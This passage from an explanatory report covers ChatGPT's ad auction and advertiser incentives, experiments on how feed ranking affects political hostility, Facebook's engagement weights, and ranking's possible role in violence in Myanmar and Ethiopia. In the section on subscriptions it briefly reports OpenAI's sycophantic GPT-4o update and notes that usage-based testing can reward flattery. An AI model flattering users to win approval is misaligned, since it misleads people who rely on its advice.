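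ChatGPT's ads appear in a labelled box below the answer, for logged-in adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. OpenAI chooses them using the same techniques as a recommender system. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), one part of the system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings and finds matching ads by approximate nearest-neighbour search. A language model then selects candidates, filters remove unsuitable ones, and an auction determines the winner and the price.

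OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, calls this a relevance-weighted second-price auction. As in a feed's ad auction, an ad's score is usually its bid times its relevance, and the winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up. An ad with a bid of $4 per click and a relevance of 0.9 scores 3.6, which beats a rival with a bid of $5 and a relevance of 0.6, which scores 3.0. The winner pays the rival's score divided by its own relevance, 3.0 / 0.9, or about $3.33 per click.

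Advertisers can pay for views or clicks, or have the system look for people likely to buy. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that most campaigns now bid for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases. OpenAI is exploring experiments that measure uplift by comparing geographical areas, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). One partner found a statistically significant uplift for a wellness brand. Another reported that WeightWatchers paid 15.3 per cent less per new customer than its benchmark for search ads, but this figure doesn't measure uplift.

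OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that it optimises them for what is most helpful to the user. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), it also ruled out ads near sensitive topics such as health and politics during the test. EconoTimes reports that the ad system uses separate models and code, which should stop an advertiser's bid from changing a particular reply. Critics at the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights object in *OpenAI's New Business Model* that users can't check whether OpenAI has subtly adjusted the answers to favour a product. Separate code doesn't determine how managers choose between two versions of the model if one brings in more advertising income.

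The same difficulty applies to time spent. When OpenAI announced plans for ads in January 2026, it said it did not optimise ChatGPT for time spent. But in its 2025 account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI listed "usage patterns" among the measures it looks at in A/B tests, so an update that made people use ChatGPT more could still have an advantage.

Some newer formats come closer to the bookshop experiment. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let people who click on an ad talk to an assistant sponsored by the advertiser. OpenAI labels these conversations as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers, as 최 (2026) reports in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* ("ChatGPT ads go beyond banners to become conversational"). The bookshop experiment gives some reason to doubt that a label protects people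 much. But someone who clicks on a shoe company's ad knows whose assistant it is, whereas the bookshop assistant appeared to be advising on the whole catalogue. OpenAI can also change an advertiser's headlines to make them more relevant, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026), so the platform may write part of the pitch as well as choose who sees it.

Other companies are divided on whether to run ads. *LLM Ads Explained* (2026), a marketing guide, reports that Google and Microsoft place ads in their AI products and that Perplexity, an AI search company, has given them up. Anthropic has said it will not put ads in its assistant Claude, according to Neowin's *OpenAI starts testing ads in ChatGPT in the U.S*.

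### Why assistants might not follow feeds

People can often check an assistant's work. If it fixes their spreadsheet, they can see whether the formulas work. Ads sold by the click also reward OpenAI, like Google Search, for sending people to another site, although ads sold by the view still favour longer conversations.

Subscriptions further weaken the incentive to maximise use. A subscriber pays the same flat fee for ten messages as for a thousand, but every message costs the company money to answer. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI calls subscriptions its long-term priority and keeps its $20-a-month plan free of ads. That plan brings in $240 a year per subscriber. At the end of August 2026, ads were bringing in $1 billion a year from more than a billion weekly users, or less than a dollar each. A change that drove away one subscriber would lose OpenAI as much revenue as ads brought in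 from at least 240 average users.

That gap could shrink, since ads were less than seven months old and still spreading to new countries. Most users also don't pay. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* gives a reported figure of 35 million subscribers among 800 million weekly users in October 2025, or about 4 per cent. OpenAI can earn money from the rest only by showing them ads or persuading them to subscribe.

Subscriptions don't prevent flattery either. OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o more than nine months before it showed its first ad. People can enjoy praise enough to pay for it, and someone whose bad business plan was praised may not discover the problem for months. Subscriptions protect users best when they can check the work, such as a spreadsheet, and least when they want personal advice, where their own approval may be the only measure of quality.

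Outsiders could tell whether a company tunes its assistant to complete tasks or to increase use if the company published how each update changed the length of conversations and the share of tasks completed. An assistant tuned to complete tasks should explain how to fix a dripping tap and then stop, while one tuned to increase use might end every reply by offering to discuss something else.

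## What happens when the ranking goal is changed in experiments?

Changing the ranking clearly changes what people see, but it has much smaller effects on what they believe and how they feel. On Facebook, Instagram and X, switching between the usual feed and a chronological one made no measurable difference to how people felt about the opposing political party. Moving hostile political posts down the feed warmed those feelings by about two degrees on a 100-degree scale.

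Most of the experiments took place in the United States and dealt with politics. Many of them measure affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the opposing party and its supporters rather than disagreement over policy. Researchers usually ask people to rate their feelings about each side on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

### Which tweets did people want?

To find out whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they wanted, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, recruited 806 users over two weeks in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person, and the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Users then answered questions about every tweet, in an order that mixed the two lists.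 This is how the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations:

| Users' answers | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| How angry the author seemed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| How angry the tweet made them feel | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether they wanted to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

A standard deviation measures how much the answers normally vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations means that a typical tweet chosen by the algorithm seemed angrier than about 68 per cent of the chronological ones. The algorithm's tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations, and they made users feel worse about that side by 0.17.

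Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. In Twitter's internal tests, the algorithm had kept people on the site longer than a chronological feed did. A ranking can therefore increase the time people spend on a site while showing them political posts they say they like less.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences by keeping the ten tweets each user most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 they had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but almost entirely because it removed tweets by the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and users' feelings about either party were not significantly different. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced the hostility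 without showing users more tweets from their own side.

The simulation had only about 20 tweets to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had picked around half of them. A platform could choose from thousands, perhaps including civil posts from the other side that users would welcome.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) found more interest in opposing views. They gave Americans aged 18 to 24 one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. The participants then divided ten coins among eight new posts of the same kinds to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources than to those from low-quality ones, but had not engaged with high-quality sources any more while scrolling.

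In follow-up interviews, 20 of these people arranged 15 posts into an ideal feed for an invented character, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. Their feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement less than randomly ordered feeds did. The participants put trustworthy sources near the top and mixed political viewpoints about as much as the engagement ranking did.

Kim and colleagues excluded anyone who showed no gap between stated and revealed preferences, so the interviews can't show how common the gap is. Their test for a gap was also easy to meet. Participants only had to engage with a low-quality post after giving that kind of content one coin or none, when an even split would have given each post 1.25 coins. The invented characters may also explain the difference from the Twitter study, because people might be more generous with opposing views when they design a feed for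 somebody else.

### What changes on the screen

Position affects clicks in a feed, as it does in search results. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's popular feed with the same posts in different positions. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place lowered the odds that people chose it by about 40 per cent. The move didn't change how relevant, trustworthy or well made they thought the post was.

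The largest experiment on real feeds began in 2016, when Twitter introduced its ranked timeline and kept a random group of users on the chronological one. In *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter*, Ferenc Huszár and colleagues used this group of nearly two million daily active accounts to measure how much further politicians' tweets reached in the ranked timeline. In six of the seven countries they studied, the ranking boosted the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. They found no evidence that it favoured extreme parties over moderate ones. The experiment ran for years, but it measured who saw the tweets, not whether they changed anyone's mind.

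Outside researchers can rarely run such a test because they don't control the ranking, but Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, lets anyone build a feed. William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans there for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. They randomly assigned each person one of three feeds: one ranked by predicted engagement, one in chronological order, and one that held back very frequent posters and toxic posts in favour of constructive discussion.

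According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), before the election the engagement feed contained about 37 per cent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed, and afterwards nearly 80 per cent more. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party and underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. But the feed had no significant effect on what they posted, liked or shared.

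Users of the third feed saw less toxic content and judged other people's standards more accurately. After the election, they also enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. Bluesky's users lean left, and Brady's team built its own engagement feed to resemble those of large platforms, so the percentages may not apply to X or Facebook.

Simulated feeds have produced similar errors about other people. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four studies with 7,295 participants, in which engagement ranking led people to overestimate how normal it was to post moralised, emotional political content. A bridging algorithm, which favours posts likely to appeal to both sides, reduced this content but made people underestimate how normal some of it was. Ranking can affect factual beliefs too. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms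 can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes an experiment in which an "intelligence" algorithm made people's factual judgements more accurate than either engagement ranking or random order did.

### Switching to a chronological feed

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta tested whether Facebook's and Instagram's algorithms were polarising people. For three months, some of the 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users in the study kept their usual feed, while others saw a chronological one. Andrew Guess and colleagues published the results in *Science* in 2023.

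The chronological feed substantially reduced the time people spent on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends. The change didn't significantly affect affective polarisation, disagreement over issues, political knowledge or other main attitudes. Related experiments that removed reshared posts or showed people less content from like-minded sources didn't reduce polarisation either.

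In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues objected that Facebook had temporarily changed its ranking after the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. They showed that these emergency measures had reduced misinformation in the usual feed, which the control group was using. Readers could therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed. In a published reply, Guess and colleagues stood by the study and said they had already cautioned that results might differ at another time or with another version of the algorithm.

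The criticism most weakens the finding about untrustworthy content. The comparison between the two feeds is still valid for those months, because both groups were studied during the same election. But if the emergency measures also made the usual feed calmer, the study compared the chronological feed with a milder algorithm than Facebook normally ran. That could have hidden an effect on polarisation, although nobody has shown that it did.

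A later experiment found a different reason why turning an algorithm off might achieve little. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 X users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter of them had been using the chronological feed beforehand. This allowed the team to study the effect of turning the algorithm on as well as off:

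| | Began chronological, stayed | Began chronological, switched | Began algorithmic, stayed | Began algorithmic, switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Viewed Ukraine's president negatively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Turning the algorithm on moved people's opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Turning it off had no significant effect on opinions. Neither change affected party loyalty or affective polarisation.

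Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is whom people follow. X's algorithm showed more conservative posts and more posts by political activists, and some users began to follow those accounts. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so these users would still see the activists' posts after turning the algorithm off. By the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had not.

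The evidence for this explanation is good but not conclusive. The team randomly decided who would switch feeds, but users had chosen their original feeds. People who made the effort to select a chronological feed may react differently to an algorithm than other users would. The opinion shift also comes from only about 1,200 people, and Republicans and independents accounted for most of it.

The result also doesn't show that engagement ranking in general favours conservatives. X's algorithm did several things at once, including adding posts from accounts people didn't follow and cutting the share of posts from news organisations from 27 to 11 per cent. With a different owner, different users or different weights, the algorithm might push opinion the other way or not at all.

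### Moving hostile posts up or down

Another method moves only one kind of post. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this on X, without the company's help, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's feed and sent it to a server, where a language model checked political posts for eight warning signs, such as partisan animosity and support for political violence. A post with at least four of these signs counted as hostile.

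The experiment covered 1,256 people in the summer of 2024. It lasted ten days, of which the first three were a baseline period with no changes. For the next seven days, the extension moved hostile posts down for some people and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds:

| Change relative to the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
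| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards (0–100) | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger while using the feed (0–100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while using the feed (0–100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Piccardi and colleagues estimate that the change in warmth equals about three years of the long-run rise in hostility between American parties. But the true effect of seeing fewer hostile posts could be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The changes in anger and sadness did not show up in the survey after the experiment, so they probably didn't last.

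Moving hostile posts up the feed had the opposite effect to moving them down, so the posts are very likely the cause. It's also unlikely that participants gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since 74 per cent reported that the extension made no difference to their experience.

In the first version of the paper, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes, though they accepted that a larger study might detect a small effect. They also found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. *Science* published a revised version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

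Experiments that hide toxic posts altogether have found a clearer downside for platforms. George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer ads. Their own posts also became less toxic.

### Five new rankings on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge invited researchers to propose better ways to rank a feed, then tested three of the entries and two rankings chosen by the organisers. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 9,386 people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a desktop computer. The test ran from September 2024 to February 2025, and a control group kept the platforms' normal rankings.

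The first ranking moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. The second also did this and moved down posts with insults and outrage. The third replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats, and the fourth added posts that contradicted political stereotypes. The fifth added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

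The five new rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by an average of 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because people became cooler towards their own party. The two rankings with significant effects were the one that added news (0.044 standard deviations) and the one that combined constructive posts with less outrage (0.042).

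The effects are small, and the statistical evidence for them is modest. The team measured ten main outcomes, and only three changed significantly. Even if the rankings had no effect on any outcome, there would be a 40 per cent chance of at least one passing the usual 5 per cent threshold, assuming the tests were independent. The estimates for all five rankings were in the direction of less polarisation, but they are not five independent confirmations because every ranking was compared with the same control group. The result looks more credible alongside Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, which found an effect in the same direction with a different method.

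Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of this decline came from adding news and from challenging stereotypes. Both brought in posts from accounts that people hadn't chosen to follow, and news can be unpleasant to read.

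The new rankings reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge says in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that it doesn't know why X was different. Stafford notes in *Another algorithm is possible* that, despite the headline, engagement fell on two of the three platforms. The three changes add up to a net loss of only 15 seconds a day.

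### Why the results differ

The experiments on partisan feeling made different changes and ran for different lengths of time:

| Study | What changed | Length | Effect on partisan feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Algorithmic to chronological feed, Facebook and Instagram | 3 months | No significant change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on or off, X | 7 weeks | No significant change |
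| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts down or up, X | 7 days | Other party 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 cooler |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings, three platforms | Up to 6 months | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

The results most likely differ because the researchers changed different things. Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. On Facebook, it reduced incivility but increased political and untrustworthy content. Piccardi and colleagues changed only how many hostile posts people saw. Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University of Rome argues that adjusting the political mix of a feed often does little, while targeting animosity has a measurable effect (quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, 2025).

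Results also depend on which outcome a study measures and when. Feelings about a party build up over many years, while an opinion about a recent news story may be easier to change. That could be why X's algorithm affected views on the Trump investigations but not partisan feeling. Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt right after each tweet, which would pick up brief irritation that a survey weeks later would miss.

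The shortest experiment found an effect on polarisation and a three-month one didn't, but they tested different changes, so comparing them can't show whether effects fade or grow over time. To find that out, researchers would have to test one ranking and survey people repeatedly, including after the feed returned to normal.

The results may also disagree partly because the estimates are imprecise. For people who turned X's algorithm on, Gauthier and colleagues' estimate is close to zero, and their figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.035 standard deviations. Their measure isn't identical to Stray and colleagues' index, but an effect as small as 0.027 would fit within that margin, so the two results may not conflict.

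None of the browser-extension studies can change what people see on their phones, where most social media use takes place, and all of them depend on volunteers willing to install the software. Of the 17,095 people who installed the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's extension, only 55 per cent kept it for a week and completed a survey, both of which were required for inclusion in the analysis.

### One user or a whole network

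In nearly all these experiments, the researchers changed the feeds of a small number of people while everyone else's stayed the same. The participants' friends kept posting as usual, and politicians and journalists had no reason to adapt. The same problem makes the clickbait model hard to test. Even the chronological feeds contained posts by people who had learned what the normal algorithm rewards.

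A simple calculation shows how this could matter. Suppose a new ranking directly reduces the average user's hostility by d degrees, and each degree makes that user's own posts mild enough to reduce other people's hostility by a further k degrees. If everybody uses the new ranking, the total effect is

d + kd + k²d + … = d / (1 − k)

With d = 1.5 and k = 0.2, the total is about 1.9 degrees. An experiment on scattered individuals would measure only the first 1.5 degrees.

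Stray and colleagues expect the effect across a whole platform to be larger than the one they measured, both for this reason and because creators would adapt. They may be right, but nobody has measured k for a large platform, and the evidence that it is above zero is mixed. In Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' experiment, people who saw less toxic content wrote less of it themselves, but the engagement feed on Bluesky had no significant effect on what people posted. Creators could also adapt by finding new ways to provoke people that the ranking doesn't detect.

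The platform could also lose more than an experiment on individuals would show. If one person spends less time on Facebook, their friends hardly notice, but if everyone does, there are fewer new posts and replies to come back for.

A platform could measure these wider effects by changing the ranking for whole groups of connected users and comparing them with similar groups that keep the old ranking. The groups would have to be fairly self-contained, because people read posts from outside their circle. Even then, a politician with followers in every group would have little reason to write differently for the few groups with the new ranking.

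## Did engagement ranking feed political hostility and violence?

Engagement ranking probably made political posts on Facebook more hostile, and it may have helped spread anti-Rohingya propaganda in Myanmar before the atrocities of 2017. There is weaker evidence that YouTube's recommendations turned large numbers of people into extremists. The evidence doesn't show that ranking was the main cause in any of these cases.

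Blaming a ranking for hostility or violence requires evidence that it favored a certain kind of post, that more people saw such posts as a result, and that seeing them changed what people did. Company researchers have sometimes documented the first two. The third is much harder to show, because the hostility usually has older causes and nobody can observe what would have happened with a different feed.

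### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family, over professionally made content. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people's wellbeing than interacting with others, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) used leaked internal documents to show that the company had a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

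Facebook measured the success of the new feed with a points system:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Facebook had some evidence for its weights. KEYT reports that the company surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, and that respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction.

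Even hostile comments could earn points. BuzzFeed's post "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race. If all of them had counted as significant comments, they would have been worth 480,000 likes. Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

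Peretti was hardly neutral, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 per cent in the first half of 2018, but Facebook's own data scientists took his complaint seriously. They concluded that the heavy weight on reshares was amplifying angry voices, and that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. The change also had benefits, because posts shared by close friends were more trustworthy and people found them more meaningful.

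Political parties told Facebook that they had adapted their posts to its new algorithm. In an internal Facebook report from April 2019, a Polish party's social media team estimated that its share of negative posts had risen from 50 to 80 per cent because of the change. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India.

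Although parties have an obvious reason to blame an algorithm for their own insults, they were admitting to something unflattering, and their accounts agree with what Facebook's data scientists found. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43 per cent rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months. This is much weaker evidence, because the period began after clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before Facebook changed its ranking, and the dispute itself could explain the rise.

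### From five likes to zero

The history of one weight gives better evidence. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, describe how Facebook changed the value of its emoji reactions, measured in likes:

| Date | "Angry" | "Love" and "sad" |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on political misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Staff twice proposed reducing the weight of angry reactions in the ranking that year, without success.

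Reason objects that "love" reactions also got the higher weight and were about 25 times as common, at 11 billion clicks a week against 429 million. This is a fair correction to the idea that Facebook simply promoted anger. At five points each, angry reactions would have supplied less than 2 per cent of the combined points from likes, "love" and "angry". But angry reactions were concentrated on the posts that worried the data scientists, so this overall share understates their effect on those posts.

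After Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, while their activity on the site stayed the same. Facebook adjusted other signals at about the same time, so the change to "angry" may not explain the whole improvement. The result is still good evidence that the weights affected what spread, and that this correction did the company little harm.

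High scores could also defeat Facebook's safety measures. The company often demoted a suspect post by halving its score. An average post scored a few hundred, but scores had no upper limit and a few reached a billion. A post with a score that high would stay at the top of the feed even after its score was halved.

In spring 2020 Facebook also cut a ranking boost for posts about politics and health. The boost had raised posts that the algorithm predicted would be commented on or shared again by people further down a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing it also reduced the spread of false content. When staff proposed a wider cut, Zuckerberg was willing to test it but not to launch it if it substantially reduced meaningful social interactions, according to an internal memo. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political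 posts.

Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is true, and it rules out Facebook as the sole cause, but it doesn't address the parties' complaint that the new ranking had made their debates nastier.

Researchers still don't know whether engagement ranking made voters more hostile. The 2020 Facebook experiment with chronological feeds can't settle the question, because users with either feed could see any extra attacks that parties wrote in response to the ranking.

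### Propaganda, moderation and ranking in Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's security forces began a campaign of murder, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 people fled. The United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in 2018 that the military was the main perpetrator and that prosecutors should investigate its commanders for genocide. It called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. The mission also called for an examination of how far Facebook posts had led to violence.

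Amnesty International's *Myanmar* (2022) goes further and says that Meta's algorithms and pursuit of profit "substantially contributed" to the atrocities. To assess that claim, it helps to separate three things that happened on Facebook at the same time: the military ran an organised propaganda campaign, Facebook failed to remove hate speech, and its ranking may have shown that hate speech to more people.

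The military's propaganda on Facebook is the best-documented part of the Myanmar case. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) cites a *New York Times* investigation that found hundreds of military personnel ran fake accounts, news pages and celebrity pages and filled them with inflammatory posts. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) traced 43 pages with thousands of hateful posts to a single network with clear ties to the military. Facebook removed the pages in August 2018, a year after the campaign of violence began. Even without engagement ranking, these pages could have reached a large audience through their followers.

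Facebook's moderation in Myanmar also failed. In mid-2014 the company had one Burmese-speaking moderator for the country. According to one investigation cited by Amnesty International, it had five in April 2018, for 18 million users, although Facebook told American legislators that it had added dozens of Burmese-language reviewers over the previous two years. In *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) acknowledged on Facebook's behalf that the company had not done enough before 2018, and reported that it by then had 99 reviewers.

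Warofka also reported that Facebook itself found 63 per cent of the hate speech it acted on in the third quarter of 2018, up from 13 per cent in late 2017. Neither percentage includes the hate speech that nobody found. This moderation failure doesn't depend on ranking either, because a chronological platform would also need to remove death threats.

### Did Facebook's ranking make it worse?

Facebook's algorithm could promote hateful posts by mistake. In 2014 Facebook helped activists in Myanmar by publishing stickers with messages such as "Think before you share", which people could post in reply to hate speech. The activists noticed that the algorithm counted the stickers as engagement and showed the hateful posts to more people.

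The most specific figure comes from 2020, three years after the atrocities. Facebook's staff investigated a video by Wirathu, a nationalist monk the company had banned in 2018, and found that over 70 per cent of its views came from "chaining", in which one video automatically follows another. Facebook was plainly promoting a video it should have removed. But according to the same internal document, chaining accounted for 53 per cent of all the time people in Myanmar spent on video. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts views and the other counts time, but people there watched a lot of video through recommendations, not only Wirathu's.

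Other evidence is from the right period but doesn't measure ranking. Victoire Rio, a researcher who worked with activists in Myanmar, found that the military and Ma Ba Tha, a Buddhist nationalist group, used clickbait headlines and asked people to like and share their posts. Both evidently believed engagement would bring them a larger audience. An aid worker told Amnesty International that in 2017 the vilest comments got the most reactions and appeared first.

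Facebook also gave publishers a financial incentive to seek engagement. In 2016 it introduced Instant Articles in Myanmar, a programme that shared advertising revenue with publishers according to how many people viewed and clicked on their articles. In 2015 legitimate news organisations ran six of the ten websites in Myanmar with the most engagement on Facebook. By 2017 they ran two, and by 2018 none. Some of the clickbait sites that replaced them spread false stories that Muslims, a persecuted minority, were hiding weapons in mosques, although not all of the sites' owners had political motives. This is much like the model in which creators use tricks to compete for engagement.

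The "meaningful social interactions" change can't explain the atrocities of August 2017, because Facebook introduced it five months later.

### From posts to violence

In detailed findings quoted by Amnesty International, the fact-finding mission said there is "no doubt" that hate speech, including on Facebook, significantly increased tension and made people more receptive to calls for violence. Violence sometimes broke out soon after a post. In July 2014, Wirathu used Facebook to share a false rumour that two Muslim men in Mandalay had raped a Buddhist employee. Four days of riots followed, and two people died. But Wirathu was already well known, and nobody has established how many people saw the post because Facebook's algorithm promoted it.

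Serious violence broke out in Myanmar before Facebook was widespread there. The International Crisis Group thought inflammatory posts were unlikely to have been decisive in the 2012 riots, because so few people had internet access. Violence can also lead to hateful posts. In a Facebook group for Ma Ba Tha supporters, interactions with posts rose by 200 per cent around 24 and 25 August 2017, when Rohingya militants attacked government forces. A correlation between posts and violence therefore can't show which caused the other.

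Amnesty International cites a study of Rwanda that avoided this problem. Killings during the 1994 genocide were 65 to 77 per cent higher in villages that could receive a radio station broadcasting hate propaganda than in those that could not. This shows that mass media can increase mass violence. Amnesty International has no similar comparison for Myanmar. Even a comparison of places with and without Facebook would measure the effect of the whole platform, including the military's pages, rather than that of ranking.

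BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which Facebook commissioned, found that people had used Facebook to incite violence, but that the relationship between posts and offline harm was "not fully understood". BSR also reasonably warned that overestimating Facebook's link to human rights violations could draw attention away from the government and the military, who did the killing. But BSR focused on how Facebook enforced its rules and said little about its ranking. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) criticises the assessment for sidestepping the hard questions that the fact-finding mission had raised.

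The mission didn't examine the algorithms either. One of its members, Chris Sidoti, told Amnesty International that the mission had no information about how they worked. The early investigations therefore reached no conclusion about the ranking's role.

Rohingya refugees sued Meta in the United States and Britain in December 2021, and Rohingya youth groups filed a complaint under international guidelines for companies. All three cases were pending in September 2022. A court can dismiss such a lawsuit without deciding what the algorithm did, for example because the claimants sued too late or because American law protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

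### Ethiopia

A single killing in Ethiopia raises a similar problem. In November 2021, during the war between the government and forces from the Tigray region, gunmen killed Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, outside his home. Facebook posts had named him and made accusations against him in the weeks before. His son, Abrham Meareg, says that he reported the posts and that Facebook didn't act in time. He and others sued Meta in Kenya in December 2022, and in April 2025 the High Court in Nairobi ruled that it could hear the case.

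The link between the posts and the victim is more direct here than in Myanmar, but it mainly supports the complaint about moderation. To show that ranking contributed, the claimants would need evidence that the algorithm spread the posts to people who would not otherwise have seen them. Hagey and Horwitz report that by April 2020, before the war began, Facebook was already changing its reshare boost in Ethiopia and Myanmar. The company therefore knew that these countries were at particular risk, but if the changes stayed in place, this part of the algorithm was weaker there than elsewhere.

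### YouTube and the path to extremism

The best-known claim about YouTube is that it leads people step by step from ordinary videos to extreme ones. In a 2018 article for *The New York Times*, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci described watching videos of Donald Trump's rallies and then getting recommendations for white supremacist videos and Holocaust denial. She suggested that the algorithm recommended more extreme videos because they kept people watching. Maximising watch time could plausibly have this effect, but one person's recommendations can't show how often it happens.

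Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2020), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, looked for such a path in over 72 million comments. They found that many people who commented on far-right "alt-right" channels had earlier commented on milder ones. This shows that people moved towards more extreme channels, but they may have followed a friend's link or searched for them. The team also collected more than two million recommendations in mid-2019. Video recommendations led easily from one group of milder channels to another, but only channel recommendations led to the alt-right. These recommendations weren't personalised, so a regular viewer might have seen different ones.

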